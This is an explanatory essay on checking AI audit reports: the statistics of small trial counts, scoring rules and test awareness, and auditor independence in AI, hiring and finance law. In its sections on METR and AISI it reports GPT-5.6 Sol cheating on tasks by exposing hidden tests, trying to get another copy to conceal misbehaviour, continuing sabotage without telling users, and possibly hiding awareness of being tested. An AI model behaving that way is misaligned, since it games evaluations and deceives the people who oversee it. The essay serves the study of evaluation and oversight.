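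Under a similar rule in STREAM, a developer can leave out a single sensitive detail and still get credit if it shows that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about it. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement like "We reviewed the confidential material." In a useful statement, the reviewer would list what they saw and say whether it matched the public text and whether any of it weakened the conclusion. Even then, readers have to trust a second organisation instead of checking for themselves.

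Companies can also protect secrets while giving auditors more access. Auditors can work on company premises or monitored computers, or each auditor can be given only part of the material. Software called PySyft is meant to let auditors run tests without either side revealing its confidential data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

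If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. The public version of the report should at least list what the company refused to show and what it removed. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research disclosed that the company had removed evidence, so readers knew they couldn't fully check the conclusions.

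Giving regulators the full version helps only if they have the time and knowledge to use it. Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers were short of both and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

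## How can a reader check an audit report's evidence, method and conclusions?

If auditors disclose enough detail, a reader can test their report the same way as a forecast, by checking whether the evidence is sufficient, the method is sound and the auditors applied it faithfully. Much of this takes only a calculator and close attention to the wording.

### Three completions in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether AI models can carry out a long cyberattack by themselves. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed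 it before.

If the claim is that Mythos can complete this attack, a single genuine completion proves it. Ten attempts are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. To find the lowest plausible success rate, a reader looks for the rate $p$ at which three or more completions would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The lowest plausible completion rate is about 7%. The highest, at which three or fewer completions would happen only 2.5% of the time, is about 65%. The 95% interval therefore includes both rates at which the model usually fails and rates at which it usually succeeds.

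AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. The success rate apparently doubled, but the two intervals overlap a great deal.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. Suppose the two versions are equally good, so that the nine completions fall at random among the 20 attempts. The probability that exactly three of them fall in the first ten is

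$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{9}}\approx 0.15$$

Adding the probabilities of every split at least this uneven, in either direction, gives about 0.37, so two equally good versions would show a gap this large in more than a third of such comparisons. With the same percentages but 30 attempts per version, the probability would be about 0.04.

The newer version may still be better. It also completed AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both results favor the newer version, and together they make a real improvement more likely than either does alone.

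The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos. Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence on Mythos's cyber abilities, mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos on a range of benchmarks. AISI's matching counts are consistent with that view, but they are weak evidence that the two models are equally able, because each model's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

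AISI also reports the average number of steps each model completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. This measure uses more of the data than the number of completions, which excludes even an attempt that stops at step 31. But a reader would also need the step count for each attempt to estimate how much of the six-step gap is due to chance.

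### No failures in 60 trials

Auditors often report that they looked for a problem and never found it. Suppose testers try 60 times to get a dangerous answer past a safety filter, and the filter stops them every time. If the filter really fails at a rate $f$, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-f)^{60}$$

If a filter's failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 trials would be 4.6%. Testers who see no failures in 60 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. Showing with the same confidence that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

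A reader can't do this calculation without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises a test in which AISI looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, would sabotage research on AI safety. AISI found no confirmed cases, but the card doesn't give the number of trials. It does report that the model showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of them, which means there were at least 31 trials, since one case in 31 is 3.2%. Finding no sabotage in 31 trials would still allow a true rate of about 9%, while finding none in 3,000 would put the rate below 0.1%.

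All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make the same result more likely in another. Suppose the 60 trials were ten attempts at each of six tasks, and a model that passes a task once always passes it. Nine of the ten attempts at each task then add no information, so the auditors have six independent results instead of 60. With no failures in six, the failure rate could be as high as 39%.

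The 3 completions in 10 attempts all come from one simulated network, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of task. On another network of the same size, the model might have failed every time or succeeded every time. This is a realistic concern, because the Mythos preview passed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set of cyber tests on every attempt. AISI's intervals for time horizons, by contrast, allow for the choice of tasks as well as for luck in individual attempts.

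Tests of safety filters have the same weakness if the 60 prompts are rewordings of one trick. A filter that catches one rewording will probably catch all 60, but a real attacker will move on to a different trick.

### One model, three time horizons

The method can matter far more than the number of trials. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

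The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a long task, passing honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first rule puts the 50% time horizon below the length of this task, and the third puts it above. METR has so few long tasks that changing the scores on several of them moves the estimate a great deal. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no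 data for some of the most informative of these tasks.

A reader should ask which scoring rule the testers chose before they saw the results. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure that depends least on a choice made afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could have used the same attempts to present the model as unremarkable or as far ahead of all its rivals.

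Fixing a rule in advance prevents that kind of selection, but the rule can still be wrong for this model. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR missed counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

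METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader checking the conclusion should therefore examine those two sources rather than the 11.3-hour figure. The trend is the weaker evidence because it indicates how capable a typical new model should be, not whether a particular model is exceptional.

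### When testers find nothing

Testers may fail to find an ability because the model lacks it or because the test was too weak to bring it out. In April, the Mythos preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness in such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems. In results reported in May, the newer checkpoint completed the simulation three times. Those results support the warning, but they don't prove that the April version could have completed it too, since the model had changed.

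Limits on computing can also hide an ability. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth task on every attempt. For the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the models' performance was still improving at that limit.

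How much a negative result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if it existed. Call that probability $d$, and let $q$ be the probability that the model has the ability, as judged before the test. If the test never gives a false alarm, the probability after a negative result is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 50%. If a test that would reveal the ability 90% of the time does not reveal it, the probability falls to 9%, compared with 41% for a test that would reveal it 30% of the time. Auditors can rarely put a number on $d$, but they can report things that affect it, such as how long they tried, which tools they gave the model and whether more computing was still improving the score. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what its models might do, because other prompts, further training or longer attempts could bring out more.

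A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once given a way in. A journalist who left out those qualifications would claim more than AISI tested.

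### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This weakens an audit most when the auditors want to know what the model will do, such as whether it will deceive its users. It can also affect tests of ability if the model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would lower $d$ in the formula above.

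In 16% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned that the model was being tested for good behaviour, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI passes on the caveat that the lower figure may not be an improvement. The newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be harder for evaluators to see. AISI's figures for the same model, 3.2% in one test and 9% in another, came from different situations, so they don't contradict Apollo's.

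When a model writes that it is being tested, auditors can exclude the affected trials. Suppose they see no deception in 200 trials, which puts the rate below about 1.5%. If the model mentions the test in 16% of them, 168 trials remain, and the limit rises only to about 1.8%. Unspoken awareness is a much harder problem because auditors can't tell which trials to exclude. If the model silently recognises every trial as a test, the auditors learn only how it behaves when it recognises a test, however many trials they run.

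Models can also misidentify a test's purpose. In one of Apollo's checks for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. In another, its accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly. These results are somewhat reassuring, because a model that misidentifies what evaluators are testing is less able to deceive them. But it may still be acting as if it is being tested, rather than as it would with a user.

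OpenAI used another AI model to look for this kind of reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found very little in replayed conversations that resembled ordinary use, and much more in impossible coding tasks. The problem should therefore affect an audit based on realistic work less than one based on contrived situations, although this evidence again covers only what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down.

A clean result is also ambiguous, because a model may hide its awareness that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such fairly open misconduct. It writes that it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that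 a test before release can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The stated conditions and the actual ones

To check whether testers applied a method faithfully, a reader can start by comparing the planned test conditions with the actual ones. In some cyber evaluations in 2026, testers misconfigured the environment, and AI models that should have had access only to simulated targets reached real systems.

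A faulty test environment can inflate a model's score by letting it look up answers on a network that should be closed, or lower the score by giving it a broken tool. A statement that the test ran "in an isolated environment" is more convincing if the auditors also describe how they checked the isolation, for example by trying to reach an outside server beforehand and keeping records of network traffic. METR's examples of cheating are also useful because they disclose that the model could reach answers meant to be hidden.

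Monitoring can reveal a problem that the plan didn't anticipate. While AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on an impossible task, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert in AISI's systems. OpenAI reports this in its system card, and also reports that the model attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

Comparisons between models also need equal conditions. In one AISI test, researchers placed models in situations where sabotage had already begun. GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued it in about 1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 1% and GPT-5.4 in 2%. But AISI could read the full reasoning only for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol continued the sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user. If the older models did the same, AISI would have found those cases harder to spot, and the older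 models' true rates could be higher than reported.

Readers can also check which version of the model was tested. Both sets of AISI results are for "Mythos Preview", so a reader who saw only the name could mistake 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 for two samples from the same system. AISI prevents this confusion by explaining that it had received a newer checkpoint.

### The developer's summary and the auditor's text

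Many readers will see METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol only in OpenAI's system card, which summarises them in one paragraph and links to the full text. OpenAI correctly reports METR's central point, that it detected an unusually high rate of cheating and didn't consider the time horizon a robust measurement. OpenAI also reports METR's judgement that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

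OpenAI leaves out all three time horizons, so a reader can't see that the choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR itself distrusts the time horizons, which is a reason for leaving them out. OpenAI also leaves out METR's comparison with other public models and its note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication.

In the summary, OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training that makes the model more persistent. METR's text does not include this explanation. OpenAI presents it as its own belief, but the sentence is in the middle of a section headed as METR's evaluation, so a hurried reader could attribute it to METR.

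The most important difference is that METR's conclusion is weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework has two danger thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. In the system card, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol below High for AI self-improvement. METR wrote only that it didn't believe the model met the Critical threshold. A model could be above High and below Critical, so METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's rating but doesn't verify it.

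A developer and an auditor can report different figures without either being wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic stated in a system card that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR's audit of the company gave 1.9 on Anthropic's own index. METR explained that it had included data from newer, unreleased models. Its 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement, so the method doesn't support quoting 1.9 as the acceleration of all AI research at Anthropic.

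### Audits that met the standard and missed the question

An audit can follow a recognised standard and still fail to answer the question people need answered. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of STRmix, the DNA program at issue in the court case described earlier. The program calculates how much more likely a DNA sample would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if the suspect had not. American forensic laboratories must test such software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover.

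These audits are meant to establish which kinds of DNA sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. Two federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the limits that a laboratory's own tests had set.

Jin and colleagues found five public audit reports, totaling more than 280 pages. All five could be read as meeting the standard. None used its documented errors to rule out any kind of sample.

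The reports also lacked clear pass marks. In tests by Maryland's state police laboratory, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample (false positives) and missed up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but its report didn't state beforehand what error rate would be unacceptable, so a reader can't tell whether 25% would have changed the conclusion. A New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

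Some of the tests left out the person using the program. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. Two of the audits gave the program the true number instead. When New York's laboratory used analysts' estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory also drew a conclusion about the software and the analyst together from evidence about the software alone. Its report stated that a trained analyst would recognise and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts did.

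The standard's wording allows this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a brief discussion can satisfy both requirements. They must run enough tests, on samples that represent their casework, but they don't have to explain how many tests are enough or state what their casework includes. Maryland's laboratory checked how consistent the program's results were with one four-person sample, while New York's used eight samples of various kinds.

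The study has limits. Jin and colleagues chose the most lenient reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, so a strict inspector might have failed some of these audits. Only one of the five reports claims to comply with the standard, and three are older than it. All five concern one program, and the field probably has about a hundred such reports. Two members of the research team often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them relevant experience but also a professional interest in its weaknesses.

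Even so, the lenient reading is right, because they asked what the standard permits. A reader who sees "compliant with ASB 018" learns that certain topics appear in the report. To find out whether the software is reliable for a damaged sample from four people, two of them brothers, the reader would have to look for tests of such samples, and might find none.

### What needs raw data or a repeat

Some checks require more than the published report. One of the New York audits shows several false positives in a graph but doesn't list their values, so nobody outside the laboratory can calculate how serious they were. Another researcher who had METR's record of each attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol could apply a different rule to the cheating, look for cheating that METR missed, and see how much the result depended on a few tasks. A reader who had AISI's step counts could test whether Mythos outperformed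 Claude Opus 4.6.

A reader also can't tell from a report what it leaves out. If a report lists ten attempts, the testers may have made only ten, or they may have made more and discarded some for technical reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. In its audit of Anthropic, METR dealt with part of this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't judge whether the evidence it could not discuss supports METR's estimate, as reported by Infobae, that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

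A reader can't find every fault by checking the raw data. If the test environment leaked answers in a way that nobody recorded, the data will look normal. To detect the leak, another team would have to build and run its own version of the test. This requires access to the same model checkpoint, which the developer controls.

A repeat also has to be large enough to test the original result. If the first version of Mythos really completes AISI's attack 30% of the time, about 92% of repeats with ten attempts each would produce between one and five completions. A second team that got either one or five would therefore not have contradicted AISI. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points would take around 80 attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens.

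## Who checks the auditors?

Besides controlling the model checkpoint, a developer often chooses and pays the auditors, decides what they can see, and has a say in what they publish. Each of these powers can make an audit misleading even when every number in it is correct.

### How a correct report can mislead

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous flaw that a competent auditor would find 60% of the time. A developer that hires one auditor has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If it privately hires three auditors who work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds nothing is

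$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

The developer can then publish the clean report. The report may contain no mistakes, but readers can't tell that two others exist.

Payment can bias an audit without anyone being dishonest. An auditor who hopes for another contract may accept a narrower question or describe a bad result more gently. Limited access can also bias an audit, because auditors can truthfully report that they found no problem in the little they saw.

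Brundage and colleagues write that when assessments use confidential information, developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication under contracts the public rarely sees. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, an arrangement that is unusual mainly because METR disclosed it.

Developers also take part in audits. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 46.6% gave the system's developers a significant role, often because auditors needed the developers' access to the data and model. Developers can take part without controlling the result, and auditors who refused all their help might miss more.

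### An audit is as independent as its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading auditors' independence instead of just declaring it. Their protocol is for audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. It also covers a newer problem, auditors' increasing use of their own AI agents. If an auditor's agent runs on the same underlying model as the agent being audited, both may overlook the same faults.

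The protocol gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who audits | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider's ordinary logs |
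| 2 | An outside organisation that the company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with outside witnesses, so that later changes are detectable |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components; fixed checks that others can repeat | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, since one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved good result. If the company won't disclose which models and tools are involved, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

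In the main example, an AI agent checks a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. The company's internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The audit scores 1 for who audits, 0 for shared AI and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what such an audit might catch. Suppose the first agent has missed 100 faults, such as duplicate invoices. They assume that 90 of these come from weaknesses the second agent shares, so it misses them too. It catches about 9.9 of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, so about 5.9 of the 100 faults are reported. The audit never detects an operator who rewrites the logs, because ordinary logs would not reveal the change.

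The authors chose these percentages rather than measuring them. When they varied the two assumptions within ranges they considered reasonable, the 5.9% became anything from 2.0% to 15.7%.

On the same assumptions, hiring an outside firm helps little if it uses the same model family. Even with tamper-evident logs, the firm catches and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with different AI and the best evidence catches and reports 51.6%. The 51.6% figure depends on how well the different AI avoids the first agent's blind spots, and it falls to 30.6% under a more cautious assumption.

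A regulator's auditor who relies on ordinary logs gets the same overall grade, 1, as that well-equipped internal team, although in the model the auditor has no chance of detecting rewritten logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Even a 3 on each doesn't show that the auditor asked the right question.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required AI audits for longer than any state law. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

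The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result.

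Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits by early November 2024, in 44 reports from 11 auditors. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications.

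That gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because the law doesn't cover some of the software and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after this problem. An employer could also see a bad result and then decide that the law doesn't apply, so published audits may show better results than unpublished ones.

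The results also look different depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because each report contains many ratios. If each report had about 30 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 70% of reports would have at least one low ratio.

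Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. If a tool selects $s$ of $n$ known applicants from a group, and $x$ more applicants of unknown background all belong to that group, its true selection rate is somewhere between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 are women, the true ratio is 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and about 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. The share falls to 28% under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

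Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave many decisions about access, evidence and interpretation to the auditor. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

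New York City checked the audits poorly. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem in 32 published audits, and the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. One audit can have several problems, so fewer than 17 audits may have been faulty. The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office.

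The law also relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department agreed to make most of the comptroller's recommended changes. By 26 November 2026, the department was adding staff and had set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The main cases WilmerHale describes, such as a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, concern other laws.

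### Inspecting financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its staff select audits of public companies, read the auditors' working files and publish what they find.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The 2024 rate for the four largest firms was 20%. The companies' accounts may still have been correct in these cases. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower than 39%, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which audits it picked.

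These figures show that experienced, licensed auditors often fail to meet detailed standards, and that outsiders can discover this by reading their files. The figures don't measure how often AI auditors fall short, or how much the inspections improve financial audits. Standards for AI audits are far less settled, which could make the audits worse and would make it harder for inspectors to agree on what counts as a deficiency.

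Inspection doesn't solve the problem of shared AI tools either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a British regulator's finding that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The New York comptroller's review is the closest example so far, but it covered only what companies had published, not the auditors' files.

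### What the laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

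Under SB 315, the developer hires the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise and must assess whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. That is much more access than most evaluators have had.

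A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This ban can't cover the audit fee, since the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor could own no shares in a developer and still depend on it for most of its income. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also mentions screening for conflicts of interest, which might catch such cases.

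The developer must publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists rules on reporting and retaining the results, which would help anyone later authorized to check them. Much of the audit is about compliance, so a developer with modest safety commitments may pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Two California bills from 2025 would have regulated auditors in different ways. The table gives their main provisions as introduced, but legislators have since amended both.

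| Rule | Who may audit | What auditors or companies report | Who can check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent outside auditor that the developer hires | A public summary within 30 days | The law has reporting and retention rules for the results |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Private bodies that the attorney general approves | An annual report to the attorney general and legislature | The attorney general, who could withdraw approval |
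| California AB 1405 (bill) | Auditors who enrol with a state agency | A report to the audited company | The agency would collect complaints about auditors |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators that the developer appoints | Their available reports, as part of the developer's report to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office |

SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection if an approved body certified their models. That could encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient body. AB 1405 would not have required anyone to commission an audit.

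Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they search early and publicly for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty.

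The code lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, which addresses one of the main sources of bias, but it still lets developers choose the evaluators. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer chose.

Illinois and the EU code would both usually get a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who performs the audit, because the developer appoints an outside organisation. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor covers only this part of independence, not shared AI or the quality of the evidence.

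### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could see decisions as they happen instead of reconstructing them from documents. They could also notice a model that the company uses internally but never submits for testing. But being inside a company doesn't give them the right to publish, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions, or hope to get a job there.

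Before relying on an embedded evaluator, a reader would want to know who can dismiss the evaluator, whether they can publish a disagreement without approval, and how soon they can take a job at the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

### Should developers choose and pay their auditors?

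There are practical reasons to let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Developers have the money, and it seems fair that they, rather than taxpayers, pay for checks on their products. They also have to trust auditors with valuable secrets and give them access quickly, sometimes days before a release. Brundage and colleagues worry that governments alone may lack the expertise and speed to audit. An auditor with several clients also has a reputation to protect, because if it approves everything, its approval will eventually be of little use to any client.

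The last argument is weaker for advanced AI than for accounting. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so losing one client could ruin an auditor. Reputation also works only if people find out about bad audits, which is difficult when the evidence is secret and nobody inspects the files.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, replacing an audit firm that the company pays with one that a regulator appoints raises the worst-case detection rate only from 77.3% to 85.9%. That difference comes directly from their assumption that the first firm reports 90% of what it finds and the second reports everything. The model doesn't test this assumption, so the result doesn't establish that payment matters less than one might expect.

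Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that changed this for some factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

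The trial is a strong argument against letting companies both choose and pay their auditors without further checks. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. A government could therefore have developers pay into a common fund while someone else assigns the auditors, or let developers choose their auditors and then check the auditors' results. Checking results is harder for AI than for factories, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions without the first auditor's help but needs access to the developer's model to repeat an AI test.
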